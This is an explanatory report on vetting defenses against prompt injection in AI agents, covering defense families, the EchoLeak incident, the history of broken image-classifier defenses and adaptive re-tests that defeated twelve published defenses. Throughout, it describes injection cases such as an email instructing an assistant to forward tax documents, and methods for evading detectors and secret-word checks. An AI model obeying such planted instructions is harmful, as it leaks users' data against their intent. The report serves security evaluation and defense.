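# How Defenses Against Prompt Injection Should Be Vetted

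## Prompt injection, the defenses offered against it, and what they claim

Prompt injection is an attack on an AI system in which text in the system's input makes it act against the intent of its user or developer. In a typical case, a user asks an AI assistant that manages email to summarize the main points of the unread messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the assistant follows it, the stranger gets the documents, even though the user asked only for a summary and may never have opened the message. This hypothetical example comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post on the security of the company's AI-driven browser.

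Such an assistant is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which writes its answers one token at a time. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools that let it search a mailbox, send a message, open a web page or pay a bill. These tools make a successful injection more harmful. A chatbot without them gives a bad answer, while an agent may leak a record or transfer money. For this reason, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats injection in agents as a problem of authorization (who may cause which action) rather than of bad content.

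The email case is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't interact with the assistant directly, but leaves text where the assistant will read it. Attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages can all carry such text. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls such attacks on agents "agent hijacking" in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system themselves, as when a customer tries to trick a shop's chatbot into giving an unauthorized discount.

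A jailbreak is a related attack with a different victim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful material that the model would otherwise refuse to produce. In a prompt injection, somebody else works against the user. The distinction is less clear when an attacker types directly into a system, but it is clear enough in the email case, where the user has done nothing wrong and bears the loss.

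### One stream of text

Before the model produces anything, the software around it assembles an input. For the email assistant, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the messages into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes its next token from the whole sequence. The developer can put a label in front of the email marking what follows as only material to summarize, but the label is just more text in the same sequence. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models therefore enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

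Databases had a similar weakness, which parameterized queries fix. When a visitor searches a website's catalogue, the site sends its database a query in SQL, a formal language for such requests. Many sites used to paste the visitor's words straight into the query, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could make the database run it. With a parameterized query, the developer first sends the query with a blank in it, and the database uses SQL's grammar to work out which parts are commands. The visitor's text then goes into the blank, where the database can treat it only as a value. Since the text can't become a command, the defense doesn't depend on anyone recognizing malicious entries.

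Narisetty and colleagues point out that natural language has no grammar that separates code from data, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A request for tax documents has the same form whether the user or a stranger wrote it. Narisetty and colleagues also cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that the models they examined kept no usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one.

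David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model confusable by nature, so its operators can only make attacks rarer or less harmful. This is hard to fault as an argument about guarantees, since nobody can promise that a trained model will keep data separate from instructions, as a parameterized query does for a database. But it leaves open how often a particular model will follow an outsider's instructions. Only measurement can settle that, and most defenses base their claims on such measurements.

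### The families of defense

The easiest defense to apply is added prompting, which changes the wording around the untrusted text and leaves the model unchanged. One published method, Spotlighting, uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from untrusted text and tells the model which to attend to. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the input also ends with that request.

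Developers who control the model itself can train it on known attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two methods that Nasr and colleagues examined, generate injected inputs automatically and train the model to stay with its original task. Developers hope the model will then also resist attacks that nobody has written yet. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the same idea on a much larger scale. An attacking model, also called GPT-Red, trains alongside a population of defending models. It earns a reward for each successful injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their task, so each side keeps facing a harder opponent.

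A detector screens the model's incoming text. It is usually a classifier, often itself a language model, that labels the text harmless or suspicious, and the surrounding software blocks whatever it flags. PromptGuard and Model Armor are examples. Following guidance from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, Narisetty and colleagues note that a detector built on a model is also open to injection. David C argues that simple lists of forbidden phrases do even worse, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

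Some detectors rely on a hidden check. In the known-answer version, the software gives the model the suspicious text along with an instruction to repeat a secret word. If the model does not repeat the word, something in the text has presumably diverted it, and the software discards the text. This method assumes that the attacker does not know about the check, which is doubtful when anyone can buy the product and study it.

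All of these are model-level defenses, which depend on a model to resist or recognize an injection. Action-level defenses are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail, so they put ordinary software between the model and its tools to decide which actions to allow. Progent checks every tool call against explicit privilege rules. CaMeL, by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks that record before a tool runs. For the email assistant, a rule might allow reading and summarizing but forbid sending attachments to unknown addresses. The stranger's instruction may still sway the model, but the software would block the email that sends the documents to the stranger.

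### What a typical claim contains

Progent's developers report that their system cut the success rate of indirect injections on AgentDojo from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent. Narisetty and colleagues cite this among the strong results for action-level defenses. Most claims in the field take a similar form, reporting a low attack success rate on a named test.

AgentDojo is an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich. According to CAISI, it simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank, each with simulated tools for the agent. Every scenario pairs a legitimate user task with an injection task. While working on the user task, the agent encounters data containing an attack that tries to make it carry out the injection task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts,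 or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. By this measure, about 40 in 100 attacks succeeded without Progent, and one in 100 succeeded with it.

An attack success rate alone would not show whether the agent was still useful, because an assistant that refuses to open email has a rate of zero. A claim about a defense therefore also needs to report utility, meaning how well the system does its legitimate work with the defense in place. CaMeL, as Narisetty and colleagues report it, let no injection through within the limits its designers set and completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 percent for an undefended agent. Whether the protection justifies losing seven tasks in a hundred depends on what the agent is used for. A bank would probably accept the loss, but a person who wants help with holiday bookings might not.

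The phrase "within the limits" refers to the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, control and resources. In the email case, the attacker wants the tax documents and controls the body of one message. The threat model must also state whether the attacker knows which defense is running and can send one email or ten thousand. Narisetty and colleagues set out a demanding version, in which the attacker controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows the whole design including the defense, and can keep revising the attack, but cannot alter the model or the software that enforces the rules. They add that disputes over whether a defense works are often disputes about the threat model. The same defense will score better against an attacker who knows less or gives up sooner.

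The attacks that come with AgentDojo make for a static test, meaning a fixed set collected without reference to the defense under examination. Such a test is easy to run, and anyone can repeat it, but very different defenses can all score well on it. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's static attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, they saw attack success rates as low as 1 percent. The set-ups differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the defenses, but two changes of wording did about as well as a layer of software that enforces rules. That evidence gives a buyer little basis for choosing between them. Static tests also leave out adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense and revised in light of its responses. Using adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defenses, most of them at success rates above 90 percent, though the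 majority had originally reported rates near zero.

### Why vetting matters now

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could extract an organization's internal data by emailing one of its employees, who did not have to click on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Aim disclosed it and said that no customers were affected.

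Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, found that the email evaded the classifier Microsoft had deployed to catch injections in Copilot, and then several further safeguards. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at multiple points. The classifier may still have been useful, since the incident does not show how many cruder attempts it had stopped. But Gruss also said that the team had spent about three months analyzing the product, and testing a defense against a fixed list of old attacks does not show whether it would withstand such a patient attacker.

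According to the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high, because its analysts judged that the attack could not alter data and that its effects stayed within the affected component. Under both ratings, the attacker needs no account and no help from the victim. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

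Gruss blamed a basic design flaw in the models, which handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and thought that redesigned models or compulsory controls in the surrounding applications might fix it. Model developers have been cautious about promising a fix. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* presents Claude Opus 4.5 as a major improvement but still calls the problem far from solved. In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security. Fogel described an architectural problem that had grown more dangerous as agents gained tools.

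The measured rates have nevertheless fallen a long way in 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. Indirect injections, the kind in the email case, succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average success rate of 3.77 percent for them against the same model, or roughly one in 27. This higher rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads other people's email.

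Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent produced no successful attack in 129 scenarios, a result The Decoder reported in an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same article mentions a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model in the line, Claude Opus 5.5, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. It also acknowledges that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings.

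These gains are real, and a skeptic who cites only the failures of 2025 is out of date, but the gains don't settle how far an operator can rely on the defenses. Willison (2026), the programmer who popularized the term prompt injection in 2022, accepts that training has made attacks much harder to pull off, but still advises against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. Willison was discussing a case in which some 6,000 attempts had failed, and observed that this doesn't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

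OpenAI's 0.05 percent figure came from a test against its own attacker, GPT-Red, whose attacks it had already used to train the model under test. OpenAI has good reason to keep GPT-Red in-house, since criminals would like to have it, but this also means that outsiders cannot rerun the experiment. OpenAI also sells the model and announced the result itself. The number may well be accurate. Whether a buyer should rely on it, or on any similar figure, depends on whom the developers tested the defense against, how they published it, and who other than its maker will vouch for it.

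## How defenses for image classifiers were published and broken

Image classifiers are programs that assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. Researchers published and broke a long series of defenses for them before prompt injection existed. The main episodes took place between 2017 and 2020, and they are the best-documented precedent for the trouble with prompt injection. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who broke many of the image defenses, later worked with Nasr on breaking twelve defenses for language models.

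An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The changed image must stay within a set distance of the original. In the most studied version, that distance is the largest change to any single color value, and the usual limit is 8 steps up or down on a scale from 0 to 255. If the original shows a truck, a person still sees a truck in the changed image, but the classifier may label it a frog.

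A defense should raise the classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Computing this figure exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that this share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on images where the first one failed.

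### Three rounds of re-testing

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and developers had turned to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. Against an attacker who did not know a detector was present, six of the ten did much worse than their developers believed. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

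One of these detectors was a network trained to recognize adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of the attacks made without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner took the detector into account, their attack succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10 percent more. Most developers of these detectors had never tried an attack that took their detector into account. Some had also tested only on digits, where several defenses did far better than on color photographs.

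The second round concerned papers accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defenses that claimed, without proof, to withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven of them owed their apparent strength to an effect that disabled the usual attacks. The paper broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat model stated in each defense's own paper. Strong attacks had become standard in evaluations by then, but developers did not find out why those attacks failed, which was a subtler mistake than the one made in 2017.

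In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then attacked thirteen defenses from ICLR and two other leading conferences. Nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. All thirteen defenses still fell well below their claimed accuracy, and most were no better than the undefended baseline model. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without working out what would beat theirs. The attacks that worked used familiar tools and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. The developers of twelve defenses conceded that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

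These counts do not give a failure rate for the whole field, because Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defenses to illustrate different strategies, and the 2018 study left out defenses that came with proofs. But Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they initially chose, so they did not drop any that proved hard to break. All thirteen had also passed expert review.

### How a failed attack came to look like security

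In the standard attack on an image classifier, the attacker computes how much the classifier's error would grow if each color value in the image changed slightly. Together, these measurements are called the gradient. The attacker shifts the image in the direction that increases the error, computes the gradient again, and repeats.

A defense can make a gradient-based attack fail in two ways. It can make the classifier robust, so that no permitted change to the image causes an error, or it can make the gradient useless for finding such changes even though they still exist. Measured accuracy under the attack is high in both cases. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for defenses whose design makes it unavoidable. They traced it to computations with no usable gradient (such as rounding), to randomness, and to very long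 chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

A defense called thermometer encoding replaces each smoothly varying color value with a coarse, stepped code. A classifier that used the encoding and was trained on attacked images reportedly kept 80 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. An attack that Athalye and colleagues designed for the encoding reduced this to 30 percent. A classifier given the same kind of training without the encoding kept close to 50 percent, so the encoding had made the classifier weaker.

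In the developers' own tests, images altered to fool a different classifier had cut the defended classifier's accuracy to 67 percent, while an attack with full access to the defended classifier had cut it only to 80 percent. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows more should never do worse. When one does, the better-informed attack is most likely malfunctioning.

Even the people doing the re-testing could have been misled. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked a detector based on random variation inside the network, it still caught 60 percent of their images. They looked into the failure, rewrote the attack and succeeded 98 percent of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a partial success for the defense. (They did rate it the best of the ten, because it forced much larger changes to the images, though on color photographs these remained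 invisible.)

### The rules of 2019

In February 2019 nine researchers, several of whom had taken part in these re-tests, published rules for evaluating defenses in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019). The rules begin with the threat model, which developers must state precisely enough that an experiment could prove their claim wrong. Attackers must stay within the threat model too. If developers claim that a defense resists changes up to a certain size, fooling it with a different kind of change may be useful research, but it does not break the defense.

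The rules adopt Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which requires a system to stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense.

The central rule is that developers must attack their own defense adaptively. Once it is finished, they should try as hard as they can to defeat it, starting by asking why existing attacks might fail. Running those attacks with default settings or testing random inputs is not enough. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for it. Another rule is to avoid testing a model with the attack used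 to train it, since this is likely to overstate its robustness.

Developers should release their code and the trained model. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study came without code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it. In the 2018 study, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as evaluating them. A defense without code may therefore remain unbroken for years because nobody has had time to rebuild it.

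The sanity checks are meant to catch attacks that are not working properly. An attack should succeed more often when larger changes to the image are allowed, and it should always succeed when there is no limit, because the attacker could replace the whole image. An attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single large step. Random noise should not find errors that a directed search misses. If any of these checks fails, the evaluation needs to be fixed before anyone draws a conclusion about the defense. Developers should also report accuracy on unaltered images, so readers can see how much the defense lowers it.

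Carlini and colleagues caution against using the list mechanically. They expect that some useless defenses would satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defenses fail at least one. A year later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could have unsound evaluations.

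### A standard test

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a test that runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the developer has nothing to adjust. A model fails on an image if any one attack succeeds. One of the four uses no gradients, which makes it harder for a defense to pass by masking its gradients. On 49 models from recent papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported in every case but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and the developers had used an attack that needed far more computation than AutoAttack.

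RobustBench turned this test into a public ranking. Croce and colleagues themselves run AutoAttack on the submitted models, and their paper reports more than 120 evaluations. The ranking is dependable partly because they exclude defenses that no standard attack can reliably evaluate, namely classifiers with no usable gradients, those with random components, and those that solve an optimization problem for each prediction.

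The fixed suite can overestimate robustness even for accepted models. The k-Winners-Take-All defense deliberately disrupts gradients, and its developers reported 52.4 percent robust accuracy. Accuracy fell to 18.5 percent under AutoAttack and to 7.4 percent under a simple adaptive attack, essentially a more persistent version of one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Croce and colleagues responded by adding an automatic warning for such cases. They also list the result of the most successful known attack beside AutoAttack's and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

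Failing a fixed suite such as AutoAttack proves that a defense is weak, since an attacker needs only one method that works. Passing is weaker evidence, because it shows only that four known attacks failed, and developers who know those attacks in advance can fit a defense to them, even unintentionally. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses they studied. Croce and Hein's position is compatible with this, since they propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test. It makes sense to run the suite first, which eliminates weak defenses with little effort, and to spend experts' time on those that remain.

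### The defenses that lasted

Two approaches held up under all this testing. In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. Madry and colleagues set out the lasting version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their method looks for the model settings θ that minimize the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where x is an image, y is its correct label, L is the size of the model's error, and the maximum is over every permitted change δ. The training program approximates this maximum by running a strong, many-step attack on each image, so the model keeps learning from nearly the worst changes the attack can find at that stage.

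In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for this method. Its developers had reported robust accuracy of about 47 percent on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack later measured 44 percent, a small correction for the field. Refinements of the same idea reached 67 percent by March 2021. The July 2026 survey *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28 percent for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, whose newest entries in that category date from 2024.

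This protection reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The leading defended model labels 93.6 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best undefended model, so the defended model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Some of that difference comes from comparing different kinds of network, so Bunzel also compared 184 robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found average accuracy losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the type of attack. Adversarial training also scales poorly to larger models and protects mainly against the type of change used in training, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

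The second approach is certified robustness, which uses a mathematical proof that no change up to a set size will alter the classifier's label, including changes from attacks that nobody has invented yet. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. If a large majority of the copies are labeled "truck", a small deliberate change can't change enough of those labels to alter the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves exactly how large a change a given majority can withstand.

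"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" certified correct labels for 49 percent of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of total size below 0.5. (The total is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, with color values on a scale from 0 to 1.) The proof is sound, but it covers only very small changes. A limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change one color value by about half its range, or every value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels by about a third of a single step out of 255.

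Smoothing has other limits. Its guarantee is probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, because the software estimates the majority from a sample of noisy copies. With the most common type of noise, the guarantee covers only changes measured by their total size. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reviews attempts to extend the method to other measures, along with negative results about it. Carlini and colleagues caution more generally that a certified score applies only to the images tested and proves nothing about the next image the system receives. They consider such proofs weaker in this respect than those for cryptographic algorithms.

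Proofs and attacks are most informative together, because a proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound. For one model trained on handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proven minimum of 93.32 percent. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96 percent, while the developers' own attacks had reduced it only to 96.38. The true value therefore lies between 93.32 and 93.96 percent, and no future attack within the threat model can reduce accuracy below that minimum. For larger and more varied images, the two bounds have generally stayed much further apart.

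Image defenses have improved, but slowly for such a narrow problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, still call robustness to small changes largely unsolved after a decade of work. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defense yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

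### From images to language models

Defenses for language models have also been tested weakly, and Nasr and colleagues judge their evaluation to be worse than that of image defenses a decade earlier. Most developers reuse fixed lists of old attacks or run a general-purpose automatic attack without adapting it to their defense. The history of image defenses is a fair guide here, and readers have good reason to discount a near-zero attack success rate based on such tests.

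Researchers testing image defenses also had an advantage that may not carry over to language models. Their automatic attacks were reliable, took little compute, and found errors far better than any person could. Once a researcher had adapted the code to a defense, the attack ran on its own. Automatic attacks on language models are slow, take a lot of compute, and are hard to tune, and Nasr and colleagues report that experts working by trial and error routinely outdo them. One well-known method makes 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens.

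Rando and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the change from images to text. An attacker can adjust a pixel's color value by a tiny amount but can't adjust a word that way, so gradients give much less guidance for attacks on text. There is also no agreed limit on how much of the text an attacker may change. Someone who emails an AI assistant can write anything, so there is no set size to use in a proof that a defense withstands all changes up to that size.

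A failed automatic attack is therefore weaker evidence that a language model is secure than that an image classifier is, because a poor search is more likely to explain the failure. Attacks that are hard for researchers are also hard for some criminals, but Nasr and colleagues object to counting that difficulty as security when a day's use of a cluster of ordinary graphics processors would overcome it.

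Rando and colleagues also worry that a successful attack has become hard to define, since people disagree about whether a given answer is harmful. This matters more for jailbreaks than for prompt injection in agents, where software can usually check whether the tax documents left the mailbox. Their concern about repeatability applies to both. Companies change their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to test the same system as the first.

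Automatic attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red have improved since these 2025 assessments, but outsiders cannot run GPT-Red on other defenses as they can AutoAttack. OpenAI's own result also involves an overlap between training and testing, which the 2019 rules advise against, so a buyer would need a second figure from an attacker that was not used in training.

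## Adaptive attacks as the test of a prompt injection defense

Adaptive attackers know the defense they face and revise their text after each response. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), both static and adaptive attackers know how the defense works, but the static attacker writes everything in advance and never queries the target, while the adaptive attacker watches what the agent does and tries again. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows the defense's prompts and decision rules and has up to ten rounds of trial and error, while the non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defense and uses the same material throughout.

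Many developers run general-purpose attack programs that revise their text as they go. But nobody has adapted these programs to the defense being tested, so they may use all their attempts on text that it easily catches.

Repeating an attack can also raise its chance of success without any adaptation. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an injection that fails once may work unchanged on the fifth try. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had three leading models attack defended models in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time when only the attacker's first message was counted, and 8.3 to 19.0 percent of the time over 15 rounds of revision. Some of that rise might have come without revision, since an attack with a 1 percent chance of success has about a 14 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries. To measure how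 much adaptation adds, a tester has to compare revised attacks with the same number of unrevised attempts.

Nasr and colleagues came closer to isolating how much knowing the defense helps an attacker when they attacked MELON, a detector that depends on a hidden check. On Llama 3.3 70B, their search program succeeded 76 percent of the time using feedback alone, with no information about MELON, and 95 percent of the time with full details. Keeping MELON's design secret would therefore not have protected it.

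### What the attacker can see

An attacker's knowledge of the defense is separate from their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. With full internals, an attacker can inspect the model's parameters and compute gradients. With output scores, the attacker sees the probability of each possible next token but nothing inside the model. With outputs only, the attacker sees just the finished text or action. Anyone can get the full internals of a downloadable model, while customers of a hosted product usually see only outputs.

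Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, also consider whether the attacker knows what the user will ask the agent to do. A stranger who emails an AI assistant can't tell whether the user will request a summary or a draft reply. An attacker without that knowledge needs text that works across many tasks, which is harder to find.

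Giving an attacker more access to a language model often fails to make the attack stronger, though it should. Hofer and colleagues tested attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model. Their best result from a gradient-based attack with full access to the model's internals was a 24.1 percent success rate, while a search program that saw only outputs reached 45.2 percent. The gradient-based attack did about as well when they replaced its gradients with random choices. As with the image defenses, the attack was probably not working properly, which Hofer and colleagues attribute to the gradient method being unstable at reasonable amounts of computation.

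A developer who reports that a defense survived an attack with full access to the model's internals may therefore have shown very little, since the result depends on who built the attack. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed specifically for StruQ and for SecAlign, the predecessor of MetaSecAlign, that reached success rates of up to 70 percent.

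### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The largest re-test of this kind is by Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They released it in October 2025, and it later joined the program of USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. It covers twelve defenses of four types: added prompting, training on known attacks, detectors, and hidden checks. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, to stop jailbreaks.

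The researchers used four kinds of attacker and chose the ones they expected to work best against each defense. The first was a gradient-based program with full access to the model's internals, which they used only on RPO. The second was a language model that learned from rewards over 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case. The third was a search program that could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. The contestants typed their attempts into a web page and watched the agent respond, without knowing which defenses they faced or whether there were any.

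The prompting defenses Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent of AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search program succeeded against both more than 95 percent of the time. Among the trained defenses, MetaSecAlign's failure rate rose from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Three detectors, Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, failed at least 90 percent of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, failed 71 percent of the time. Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret word, failed every time, although its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The two jailbreak defenses failed in 96 to 100 percent of cases.

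The search program's results also depended heavily on the model behind the defense. The table gives attack success rates on up to 80 AgentDojo scenarios for two models current in 2025.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
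| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini the static attack never worked, even with no defense in place, so a vendor could have added any product to that model and truthfully advertised an attack success rate of zero. The adaptive attack did show a difference, with Spotlighting cutting its success rate from 75 to 47 percent. This fits badly with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompting defenses add no robustness beyond that of the undefended model. The difference is large for 80 scenarios, even though the search program's results vary a good deal from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini too.

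Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defenses. They tested each one largely as its developers had, so StruQ's 100 percent and PIGuard's 71 percent come from different tasks and different attackers. Even in the table, where the tasks are nearly the same, a defense can have a lower rate because it stops the agent from completing tasks in general. With PIGuard, the agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39 percent of its legitimate tasks, compared with 74 percent without it. Nasr and colleagues also left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have failed automatically in most of the chosen scenarios.

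People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. This gap overstates the advantage of an individual person over the program, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

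Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own defenses by hand, since they are often best placed to know the weak points, and make it easy for outsiders to try. They also want companies to give human testers the details of every defense in the system. They caution that surviving a test doesn't prove a defense is robust, only that the test failed to break it.

### How much of the drop comes from adapting

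Other teams have found the same pattern with different defenses and models. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses against an attacker with full access to internals. The attacker got past all eight, with a success rate above 50 percent each time. On one of the two agents, ordinary attacks succeeded only 9 percent of the time even with no defense, so they were too weak to show whether a defense worked. The models were small and already old at the time, and the test used only 100 cases.

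*Locks Tested Without Burglars* gave AI coding assistants, a cheaper kind of tester, the code of three defenses, Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants raised attack success rates by as much as 50 to 60 percent. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) found that an adaptive attacker can get around the secret that Data Sentinel relies on.

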